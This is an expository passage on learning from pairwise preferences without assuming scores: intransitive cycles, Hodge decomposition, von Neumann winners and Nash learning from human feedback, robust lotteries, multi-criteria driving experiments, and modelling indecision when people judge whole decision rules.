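Nearly every model so far has given each option a score. Scores can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A learner can instead record how often each option beats each other option, without assuming that the results come from scores.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call such a record a preference model. For any two options y and y′, it gives P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. For a single patient, the probability can describe how often she chooses y when asked the same question repeatedly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which this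 probability depends only on the difference between the two options' scores.

Scoring the clinic's 286 gambles means estimating 285 gaps between scores, while a preference model without further structure has 40,755 unknown frequencies, one for each pair. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore assume that the table of frequencies has approximately low rank, so a few numbers for each option are enough to predict all its comparisons. Munos and colleagues use a neural network that takes both responses as input together. It can start as a language model that picks the better of two answers, and then learn from human comparisons. These methods still assume that similar pairs get similar comparison results, but they don't force the options into a single order.

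### How a cycle arises

Suppose nine outcomes are worth 1 to 9 to the clinic's patient, and three bookings each have three equally likely outcomes:

| Booking | Values of its outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A patient who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the three. Another patient might choose, from any two bookings, the one more likely to turn out better. Of the nine equally likely pairings of an outcome from X with one from Y, X is better in five, because the 9 beats everything in Y and both the 2 and the 4 beat the 1. Likewise, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although she ranks the nine outcomes consistently.

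In *Value functions lead to non-transitive preferences*, MacIver uses dice of this kind to argue that someone with a value for each outcome should prefer the gamble that will probably give the higher value, even if the other has the higher expected value. He later wrote that he was less sure of this. The rule's weakness is that it ignores how much better or worse an outcome is. A patient who followed it would give up HL for a 60% chance of HS and a 40% chance of LL, however terrible LL was.

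A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. If one patient ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A single person can produce the same cycle by choosing whichever option is better on most of three attributes. Researchers have long disagreed about how often individuals have circular preferences, though *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found them in human preference data.

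### Splitting the answers into scores and a cycle

One response to a cycle is to find the scores that fit the comparisons best and measure the remaining error. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this by least squares. Suppose the patient prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. These numbers could be Bradley-Terry gaps or strengths she stated herself. When every pair has equal weight, an option's score is its total winning margin minus its total losing margin, divided by the number of options. A scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, B scores 0 and C scores −1/3.

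| Preference | Recorded strength | Explained by the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The leftover is the same for every pair, so it is a pure cycle. The squares of the recorded strengths add up to 9, with 2/3 coming from the scores and 25/3 from the cycle, so the scores explain only 7% of the data. They also rank A above C, although the patient prefers C. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of check a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking, and they advise against trusting a ranking when the leftover is large.

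Preferences can have a cyclic part even when they fit a single ranking. If the patient instead prefers A to C by 1, she ranks the options A, B, C. Their scores become 1, 0 and −1, but a cycle of 1 is left over and makes up a third of the variation. This is because the gaps of 2 between A and B and between B and C should add up to 4, but the recorded gap between A and C is only 1. Xing's check on the Chatbot Arena votes tested for the same kind of mismatch, so it could find one even if every majority agreed with a single ranking.

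With more options, some of the leftover comes from inconsistent triangles like the ones above, and the rest comes from longer loops, such as four options that the patient has compared only in a ring, each beating the next. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) offers the rough interpretation that triangles show inconsistency among items ranked close together and longer loops show inconsistency among items ranked far apart. If nearly all the leftover comes from triangles, we can trust that the 4th item is better than the 60th, but not that the 27th is better than the 28th.

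Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles may be a real feature of the data and not just error. A model that learns only scores discards them without warning. For example, if a neural network learns scores from comparisons that follow a ranking except for one loop, it can still recover roughly the right ranking, but the scores near the loop end up closer together. Close scores can mean that the person values the options about equally, as with X, Y and Z, or that she has strong preferences that go round in a circle. If three options in a loop each beat the next 99% of the time, they get equal scores, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. Only the original frequencies show which kind of preference the person has.

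### A mixture that no option beats

The other response is to keep the cycle and change what counts as the best choice. A Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority of comparisons, is an obvious choice when one exists, but a cycle has none. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) propose choosing at random, with probabilities that give at least an even chance of beating any option. They call this mixture the von Neumann winner. Voting theorists have known it since the 1960s and call it a maximal lottery.

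If the strengths of 2, 2 and 1 are Bradley-Terry gaps, A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and C beats A 73% of the time. The winning margins (the share of comparisons won minus the share lost) are 0.76, 0.76 and 0.46. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the mixture is 38% A, 23% B and 38% C. Against A, the mixture wins 50% of the time when it draws A, 12% when it draws B and 73% when it draws C, which gives 50% overall. It also wins 50% of the time against B and against C. B gets the smallest share because it is there to counter C, and C beats A by the smallest margin.

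Such a mixture always exists. Suppose two players each pick a mixture, and the winner is the one whose draw people prefer. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the highest chance of winning the first player can guarantee equals the lowest chance the second player can limit her to. The players are in identical positions, so this chance must be 50%. The first player therefore has a mixture that gives her at least a 50% chance of winning, whatever mixture the second player picks.

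If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner gives it all the probability. Among the clinic's three improvements, that is Saturday opening, whereas the Bradley-Terry scores favoured phone advice. Adding copies of an option makes no difference, as Dudík and colleagues point out, whereas it can change the Borda winner. But the method uses only how many people prefer each option, so it treats the two reminder systems that split the votes evenly as equal, even though one has supporters who care eight times as much.

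### Utilities for pairs of outcomes

In 1982 the economist Peter Fishburn gave a theory of individual choice with the same mathematics. A person has a number φ(x, y) for each pair of outcomes, which says how strongly she prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) is its negative. She prefers gamble p to gamble q when

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ·qⱼ·φ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

is positive. The theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. "Skew-symmetric" refers to the change of sign when x and y swap places, and "bilinear" to the averaging over the probabilities of both gambles. Unlike the quadratic utility that fitted the receptionist's coin toss, it pairs outcomes of two different gambles.

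*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) notes that expected utility is the case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). If φ is 1 for any better outcome and −1 for any worse one, the formula describes the patient whose preferences over X, Y and Z were circular. The formula also fits Allais's choices if φ is 1 for five million euros against one million, 11 for one million against nothing, and 13 for five million against nothing. The preference for A over B is then 0.01 × 11 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.01, and the preference for D over C is about 0.08. Under expected utility, the third number would have to be 1 + 11 = 12, which would reverse the second preference. Economists still use this more general theory. For example, *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) applies it to dividing objects fairly by lottery.

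A person with circular preferences seems easy to exploit, since she would pay a little for each swap around the circle. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, reply that the exploitation works only because the exploiter offers her the options in separate small sets. If she could choose any mixture from the start, she would pick her favourite and no later offer would tempt her. The patient's favourite is an equal chance of X, Y and Z. But if the draw gives her Y, she would pay to exchange it for X. So she is safe from exploitation only if nobody can make her an offer between the draw and the appointment, or if she sticks to her plan.

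### Training a language model to win comparisons

Munos and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They aim for a model whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. If two copies of such a model compete to give the preferred response, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name, Nash learning from human feedback.

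Munos and colleagues first train the preference model on pairs of responses. In each round of training, the language model writes one response to a prompt and an opponent writes another. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current language model and the original one. The preference model estimates the probability that the language model's response is preferred to the opponent's. The language model receives that probability as its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Munos and colleagues prove that the method converges to the equilibrium of the game with this penalty when it works on a full table of probabilities.

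The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in text summarisation, one version of the approach won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained on reward scores. Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't show directly that people prefer that version's summaries. Other researchers have since extended the approach to image generators, in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), and to games with more than two players, in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025).

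Cycles may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the game to a set of responses that a model has already written. In 73.8% of samples of 64 responses, the response with the best average record also beat every other response individually. In those samples, the equilibrium was that single response, which a simple average would also pick. Mixing could have been necessary in at most about a quarter of the samples.

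Munos and colleagues also hope that the equilibrium will reflect the diversity of people's preferences. In their example, the preferences of three almost equally large groups form a cycle among three responses. A reward model scores one response slightly higher, and training on that score produces that response every time, while the equilibrium uses all three about equally. This mix depends on the cycle. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a population split almost evenly between two responses. Both methods then produce the slightly more popular response every time, so nearly half the population never gets the response it prefers.

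Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite to appear in proportion to the group's size, but comparisons of pairs can't fully determine those sizes. Suppose half the clinic's patients rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is the first choice of half the patients in the second case but of none in the first. Kim and colleagues' method therefore works out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons and guarantees each group's favourite a probability at least loosely tied to the group's size.

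### When the mix of people changes

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the von Neumann winner can depend heavily on who answers. In its example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, which makes a cycle.

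If 49% of the users speak English, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 overall, and the mixture is 49.5% model 1, 1% model 2 and 49.5% model 3. If 51% speak English, model 1 beats both others and makes up the whole mixture, so a change of two percentage points in the population removes model 3 completely.

Khalaf and colleagues propose using a robust lottery, the mixture with the best guaranteed win rate over a range of plausible populations. In their example, if English speakers could make up any share of the population, the robust lottery is two-thirds model 1 and one-third model 2. In either language group, it wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Model 3 gets no share because both groups prefer model 2.

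They also applied the method to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version divided the probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust version raised the lowest win rate among the language groups and slightly reduced the highest. However, a system that can detect a prompt's language needn't choose at random between models that suit different languages. Dudík and colleagues allow for this by comparing rules that choose an action from the available information, and by choosing at random among the rules only if no single one beats the rest.

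### The assumption that remains

None of these methods assumes that options have scores, but they all assume that a mixture can be compared with an option by averaging over the mixture's parts. Munos and colleagues define a mixture's chance of beating an option as the average of its parts' chances of beating that option, weighted by each part's probability in the mixture. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same definition. Fishburn's formula averages strengths of preference in the same way.

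If people only ever compare one drawn response with another, the average is correct by definition, because it is the share of draws that win. Using it to claim that people would prefer the mixture itself requires an assumption. The receptionist who would rather toss a coin than choose between Ana and Ben violates both this assumption and the independence axiom. Someone who asks a chatbot the same medical question twice may also object to getting opposite advice, even if each answer would do well in a comparison on its own.

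Brandl and Brandt illustrate the assumption with 100 delegates who must choose a national budget. Proposal A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The best mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, with no share for a fourth proposal. The delegates can divide the money in those proportions instead of holding a lottery. But this treats a blended budget as if it were a lottery over the original proposals. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that it leaves out diminishing returns and cases where spending on one department makes spending on another more useful.

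*Preference learning along multiple criteria* gives an example with self-driving cars. Policy A drives comfortably, policy B drives fast, and 60% of people prefer A to B. If we averaged these preferences, a half-and-half mixture of the two would beat A only 45% of the time, because half its draws are A, which ties and counts as half a win, and the other half are B, which wins 40% of the time. But in the example, a majority prefers the mixture to either policy because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

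### An experiment with driving styles

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues looked for this effect in people's answers. They built five driving policies, A to E, and recorded them in simulation on an empty road, a course of cones and a road with other cars. Fifty people recruited online compared all ten pairs. They said which policy in each pair was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would choose overall. C beat every other policy overall, so it was the von Neumann winner.

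The researchers then made two mixtures. R1 spread its probability over all five policies, with about 30% each on C and E. R2 put 65% on E, 31% on C and very little on the others. In a second round, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. The table compares their answers about C with the figures predicted by averaging the first round's results.

| Question | R1 over C: predicted | R1 over C: observed | R2 over C: predicted | R2 over C: observed |
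|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |

Averaging predicts that both mixtures will lose to C by similar amounts. Instead, 66% of people preferred R2 to C (p = 0.0298), while 71% preferred C to R1. The p-value tests only whether R2 beats C, but the researchers' hypothesis would have been supported if either mixture had won. Correcting for these two chances roughly doubles the p-value, to about 0.06. The 24-point gap between 66% and the predicted 42% is more striking, since the standard error of a share like 66% among 41 people is about 7 points. Some of that gap could still come from errors in the first round or, if the two rounds had different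 participants, from differences between them.

The experiment also doesn't cleanly test how people judge gambles over whole drives. The car drew a new policy from the mixture every 18 steps, and the two longer drives lasted 80 steps, which allows five draws. R2 would use a single policy throughout such a drive only about 12% of the time. Most participants therefore watched a car that changed its style mid-drive, which is a new way of driving rather than a gamble between the old ones. A car that alternates between E and C might be smoother than either, or might look more careful, so people could prefer it without caring about risk itself.

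The researchers could run a cleaner test by drawing one policy at the start of each drive and keeping it throughout. They could tell people the odds, or show them many drives from each mixture, and ask which mixture they would rather have in their own car. Comparing those answers with choices between single drives would show whether people value the mixture differently from its parts.

### Asking about separate criteria

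Bhatia and colleagues address this by collecting comparisons on each criterion separately and assuming averaging only within a criterion. Someone must then specify which combinations of results are acceptable, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and 40% on speed. The Blackwell winner is the mixture of policies that comes closest to this target against the opponent it does worst against. They named it after David Blackwell, a mathematician who studied games with several payoffs.

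Suppose 80% of people find A more comfortable than B, and 80% find B faster. A wins only 20% on speed against B, missing the 40% target by 20 points. An equal mixture wins 35% both on comfort against A and on speed against B, so it misses by only 5 points, and no other mixture does better. A weighted sum of the criteria can't express the requirement that a policy be acceptable on both. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie, and with any other weights either A or B wins outright. Bhatia and colleagues prove that their method can reproduce the result of any set of weights and can also produce results that no set of weights can. In the driving study, C won under all nine sets of weights they tried.

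Somebody has to supply a target instead of weights, and the results depend on that target. The researchers fixed two targets before collecting any data, and used them to produce R1 and R2. Both targets emphasised safety, but one produced a mixture that clearly lost to C, while the other produced a mixture that beat it. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a good target can be found automatically.

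The remedy assumes that averaging holds within each criterion, and the table also casts doubt on that. If it did hold, the predicted and observed shares would be close in the last five rows, but most are far apart. Averaging predicts that 44% of people would choose R2 as more conservative than C, but 71% did. Switching policies during the drive could also explain these gaps, so the data don't show that averaging would fail for true gambles. But they don't support the idea that averaging is safer for single criteria than for overall preferences.

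A more direct remedy is to list important mixtures as options and ask people about them, as the clinic did when it scored gambles as separate items. If the receptionist can choose between Ana, Ben and a fair toss, the toss beats both and wins outright. The preference model then needs no assumption about how she values that toss, but it still needs one for a toss with any other odds, unless the clinic asks about that too.

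## Judging decision rules as a whole, and leaving comparisons undecided

The receptionist can compare a coin toss with choosing Ana or Ben because all three options concern one appointment. A scheduling system needs a rule that covers every appointment. If it learns that rule by adding up answers about individual cases, the rule is evaluated case by case rather than as a whole, even though each answer is a holistic judgement of its case.

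### Two patients who should be treated alike

Suppose two patients have the same condition, and each can have treatment a or treatment b. Their doctor thinks the treatments are equally good and cares only that both patients get the same one. The four possible rules are aa, ab, ba and bb, where the first letter is the first patient's treatment and the second letter is the second patient's. She values aa and bb at 1 and ab and ba at 0.

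If the clinic asks her which treatment the first patient should have, she has no reason to pick either, because treatment a is better by 1 if the second patient gets a and worse by 1 if the second patient gets b. The same is true if it asks about the second patient. Her answers will split evenly on both questions, and a learner will conclude that all four rules are equally good.

No other scores for the separate cases would work either. If each rule's value is the first patient's score plus the second's, then aa and bb together include each of the four scores once, and so do ab and ba. The two pairs must therefore have the same total, but the doctor's values total 2 for aa and bb and 0 for ab and ba. Separate scores can't even reproduce her ranking, because if aa and bb both scored higher than ab and ba, their total would be higher too.

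The problem remains with more patients. Suppose there are 500 matched pairs and she values a rule by the share of pairs it treats alike. Changing one patient's treatment raises that share by 1/500 under half of the possible rules for the other patients and lowers it by 1/500 under the rest.

### From priorities to answers

Flanigan and Si built a general model of people who judge whole rules, in which a person has several priorities and each priority ranks every possible rule. Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups and the rule decides which group to spare. Someone might want the rule to save as many people as possible, to save her own family, and to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each priority also has a utility function over rules, scaled so that the utilities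 of any two rules differ by at most 1.

To answer a question about one case, the person has to turn these rankings of rules into a verdict on two decisions, y and y′. For each priority, the model fixes what the rule does in all other cases (the "background rule") and calculates how much better the whole rule would be with y than with y′. It repeats this for every possible background rule and combines the results into one number, for instance by averaging. It then multiplies each number by the weight of its priority and adds up the evidence for y and for y′ separately.

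Keeping the two totals separate lets the model represent indecision. If their sum is below a threshold τᵣ, the person is indifferent, because too little is at stake. If the sum reaches τᵣ but the totals differ by less than a fraction τₖ of that sum, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the decision with more evidence. The table shows three cases with both thresholds set to 0.25.

| Evidence for y | Evidence for y′ | Sum | Difference | Result |
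|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Prefers y |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it can't distinguish the first two cases. At the error rate in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it predicts that the person will choose y 62% of the time in both.

Flanigan and Si prove that models that score each decision are exactly the special case in which both thresholds are zero and every priority is "perfectly separable", meaning that the gap between y and y′ is the same size whatever the rule does elsewhere. In one direction, the proof treats the sum of a rule's scores as a single priority. In the other, it picks any background rule, inserts each decision into it, and uses the weighted utility of the result as that decision's score. Because the gaps don't depend on the background, these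 scores reproduce every answer and lead to the same best rule. A developer who fits such a model therefore assumes that the cases are separate and that any indecision is noise.

### What answers about single cases leave out

Suppose the clinic has two appointments to give out, on Monday and Tuesday, and the receptionist is related to Ana but not to Ben. The receptionist gives a weight of 0.9 to equal shares and 0.1 to helping her family.

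| Rule | Equal shares | Family | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appointment each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

If the clinic asks the receptionist about Monday alone, equal shares favours Ana if Ben gets Tuesday's appointment, and favours Ben by the same amount if Ana gets it. These cancel out, leaving only the family priority. The same happens with Tuesday, so her answers lean towards Ana on both days and the system gives Ana both appointments. That rule is worth 0.10 to the receptionist, when she could have had one worth 0.95.

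Flanigan and Si call a priority "perfectly inseparable" if its gaps all have the same size and point each way under exactly half of the background rules. They prove that removing such a priority doesn't change the answers, apart from an overall scale that a learner can't distinguish from the person's error rate. The receptionist's answers would fit any weight on equal shares from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Even a more sophisticated learner couldn't determine the weight, because the answers don't contain that information.

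The proof assumes that the person treats all background rules alike. A real receptionist might remember that she has just given Ana Monday's appointment, and choose Ben for Tuesday. Her answers would then show some concern for equal shares, but the learner wouldn't know what she had assumed. The clinic can avoid this by stating the background. If it tells her that Ana has Monday's appointment and asks who should get Tuesday's, she is comparing two whole rules that differ in one case. She will choose Ben if her weight on equal shares is above one third, so the learner finds out more about that weight from this one question than from any number of questions about Monday or Tuesday alone.

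Other priorities do affect the answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose the receptionist only wants Ana to get 55% of the appointments and Ben 45%, and she scores a rule as minus the sum of the squared distances from those shares. One appointment each scores −0.005, both to Ana −0.405, and both to Ben −0.605. Giving Ana Monday's appointment therefore gains 0.6 if Ben gets Tuesday's and loses 0.4 if Ana does. If the receptionist averages the two, she favours Ana by 0.1 for Monday, and by the same amount for Tuesday. A model that scores each day separately fits her answers perfectly and gives both appointments to Ana, although one each would almost match the shares she wants.

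Sometimes no such model fits. Flanigan and Si note that inseparable priorities can produce circular answers. So some of the inconsistency researchers find in comparisons may come from questions that leave out the rest of the rule.

### What forced answers cost in simulations

Flanigan and Si studied indecision separately, using simulated people whose priorities were all separable. Each cared about five features of the candidates for a benefit, and the researchers drew 40 sets of true weights at random. The learner chose its own questions and assumed that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. Both thresholds were 0.25. Simulated people who were undecided had to choose by some other method.

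| How she chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed her most important relevant feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is expressed as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst of five candidates. The worst-case loss is the most that the learned rule could lose on any set of candidates, as a share of the largest possible gap. The average losses are small, even though the errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the maximum, because the best of a set of random candidates often stays best when the weights are somewhat wrong. The errors could still lead to a worse choice for some patients.

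In another set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these answers reduced the error in the weights to below 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 2) after about 25 questions. A learner restricted to forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worse still, with an error of 0.34. After 25 questions, the average losses for the three learners were 0.03%, 1.2% and 1.8%, respectively.

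Indecision can reveal more about how a person weighs their priorities than a forced choice. Suppose one candidate is better by 0.8 on the first of two priorities, and the other is better by 0.8 on the second. If τₖ is 0.2, the person is in conflict only when the weight of the first priority is between 0.4 and 0.6. A forced choice made without error would show only whether that weight is above or below 0.5.

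The learner did almost as well when people had a single "undecided" answer as when they could distinguish indifference from conflict. It also learned almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds itself. Forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

The savings would probably be smaller with real people. The simulated people sometimes confused conflict with a clear preference, but they never misjudged whether enough was at stake to rule out indifference. Many of their answers therefore gave the learner error-free information about the weights. Flanigan and Si add that real people might overuse an "undecided" option to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when the learner can't choose its questions.

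### How people answer hard questions

Separate evidence suggests that people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews by Keswani and colleagues in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, correcting themselves or saying that the choice was hard, and eight did so in at least two of the three choices. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" when choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and one who had no dependents and would live 20.

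The count includes phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which can be habits of speech, so it shows that people often hesitate but not how often they truly cannot decide. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) provides more direct evidence. It asked people to choose between kidney patients described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Flanigan and Si report that participants often used an explicit indecision option when they had one. They also cite experiments on moral dilemmas in which many people said they felt conflicted as they made each judgement.

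Repeating a question can help show whether an answer that seems firm is stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies, in which 30 and 82 people judged kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some cases appeared in every session. Flanigan and Si cite this work as part of the evidence that such comparisons can be difficult, unstable or made with little confidence.

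The wording of the extra option matters too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models similar choices, with a third option such as "Flip a coin" or "Both patients deserve the kidney". A person who picks the coin might be indifferent or torn, or might want both patients to have a fair chance, as the receptionist does. Someone who says both deserve the kidney hasn't said what should happen to it. A clinic that wants to measure indecision should therefore ask about it separately from any preference for a lottery.

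### Indifferent, unsure or unable to compare

The completeness axiom of expected utility theory rules out being undecided, because it requires a person to prefer one of any two options or judge them equally good. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, calling it "very dubious" whether the axiom is an appropriate idealisation. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who developed a version of the theory without the axiom in 1962, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He questioned whether a rational person must be able to rank everything, as well as whether real people can.

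Suppose the clinic's patient can't choose between surgery and tablets. She may be indifferent, she may not know which is better for her, or the two may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Philosophers test for indifference by slightly improving one option. The clinic adds something minor to the surgery, such as a private room, and checks that she prefers surgery with the room to surgery without it. If she was indifferent between surgery and tablets, she should now choose surgery with the room over tablets, so if she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent.

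| Why she can't choose | Small improvement to one option | More information or time |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Settles the choice | Isn't needed |
| Ignorance | May leave her unsure | May settle the choice |
| Incomparability | May leave her undecided | Leaves her undecided |

The test can distinguish indifference from ignorance and incomparability, but it can't tell those two apart. To do that, the clinic could tell her more about recovery times and side effects, or let her talk to former patients. If she then decides, her earlier indecision was probably due to ignorance. If she still can't decide, she may still be ignorant of something, including what she would want on further reflection, so incomparability is hard to prove.

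Flanigan and Si use "indifference" in a looser sense than this strict one. In their model, differences that are too small to matter don't produce a preference, but they can add up. With one priority and a threshold of 0.25, a person is indifferent between rules worth 0 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.3, but she prefers the rule worth 0.3 to the one worth 0. A small improvement may therefore leave her indifferent only because it is too small, so the clinic should check first that she cares about the room.

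### Using several utility functions at once

A theory without completeness can replace the single utility function with a set of functions. The person likes x at least as much as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a utility as y. If some functions rank x higher and others rank y higher, she has no preference either way. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests thinking of this as a unanimous vote among several complete preferences, which might belong to one person or to the members of a group.

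Suppose the patient's set contains two functions. Both give HS a utility of 1 and LL a utility of 0, but the first gives HL 0.7 and LS 0.5, while the second gives HL 0.4 and LS 0.6, so she can't compare HL with LS. She prefers HL to a gamble on HS or LL if the chance of HS is below 40%, and prefers the gamble if it is above 70%. Between those figures she is undecided. Raising the chance from 50% to 55% definitely improves the gamble, but it doesn't settle her choice, just as the private room didn't.

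She still obeys the independence axiom, because under each function the common part of two gambles doesn't affect which one ranks higher. But if the clinic forces her to answer and searches for the utility of HL by halving, it will end up with a precise number between 0.4 and 0.7 that depends on how she happened to answer when she was undecided.

Flanigan and Si's account of conflict is closely related. If we ignore the indifference threshold, a person in their model prefers y when the evidence for y is at least (1 + τₖ)/(1 − τₖ) times the evidence against it. When τₖ is 0.25, this ratio is 5/3. Equivalently, y must win under every weighted sum of her priorities in which each original weight is multiplied by some number between 1 and 5/3. Her conflict can therefore be understood as uncertainty about the exact weights. When τₖ is 0, there is only one set of weights, so she is never in conflict.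 When τₖ is 1, a single opposing priority prevents a preference.

### Should the clinic insist on an answer?

The strongest practical reason to insist on an answer is that someone will get the appointment whether or not the person being asked can decide. A system that learns only that she is undecided needs another way to choose. Forcing an answer also discourages people from skipping questions they could answer with some effort, and in the simulations it did little harm on average.

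Incomparability can also lead to bad exchanges. Suppose the patient has a booking for surgery with a private room. She can't compare it with tablets, so she may agree to swap. She can't compare tablets with surgery in a shared ward either, so she may agree to swap again. She is then worse off than when she started, because she has lost the private room. But incomparability allows these swaps without requiring them. She can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up, and a system acting for her could keep track of the options she has given up.

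The main objection to forcing an answer is that it makes an arbitrary choice look like a considered one. Someone torn between her mother and 1,000 strangers may press a button, but a developer shouldn't treat her answer as her settled view. Flanigan and Si prove that, when priorities are perfectly separable, being undecided about one case is the same as being undecided between two whole rules that differ only in that case. Forcing an answer therefore also hides whether she would accept either rule or finds both troubling. A clinic could accommodate other people's wishes when a person would accept either rule, and refer the case to a human when she finds both troubling.

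The clinic can combine the two approaches by asking the patient whether she has a clear preference and, if she doesn't, what she would choose if she had to. The system can then act on her forced choice without the learner treating it as an ordinary preference. Asking both questions takes slightly longer but loses less information than asking either alone.

### What comparing whole rules would demand

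Questions about whole rules could reveal priorities that questions about single cases don't, but they are much harder to ask. Even with two possible decisions for each of 20 patients, there are 1,048,576 rules and about 550 billion pairs of rules. A judge would also need to know how often each kind of case occurs. For example, someone who cares about equal shares can't evaluate a rule that favours urgent patients without knowing which groups tend to have urgent needs.

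The clinic could summarise each rule, for example by showing the share of long waits in each district. The judge could then compare two rules quickly, but the clinic would decide which patterns she sees. If it shows waits by district and the rule discriminates by age, she won't notice. The clinic could also show small groups of cases together. Two matched patients are enough to test equal treatment, and the two appointments for Ana and Ben are enough to test equal shares between them. But a small group of cases can't show whether a district has too many of the long waits over a year.

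Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. The learner would translate these statements into utility functions over rules and use comparisons to estimate each function's weight. Later asking people to explain particular answers might reveal further priorities. This would let people choose for themselves what the model takes into account and check the result.

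Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the translation is a weak point. "Treat like patients alike" might mean that the rule should do so as often as possible, or that it must always do so. A rule that treats 499 of 500 matched pairs alike scores 0.998 on the first reading and 0 on the second. The learner could consider both readings and ask about a rule that scores differently under each. Flanigan and Si leave the best way of eliciting priorities to future experiments with people.

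Some weights also can't be learned from single cases, even when the priorities are known. If the receptionist says she cares about equal shares and about her family, her separate answers about Monday and Tuesday still won't show which matters more to her. The clinic would have to ask whether she would rather give Ana both appointments or give Ana and Ben one each.
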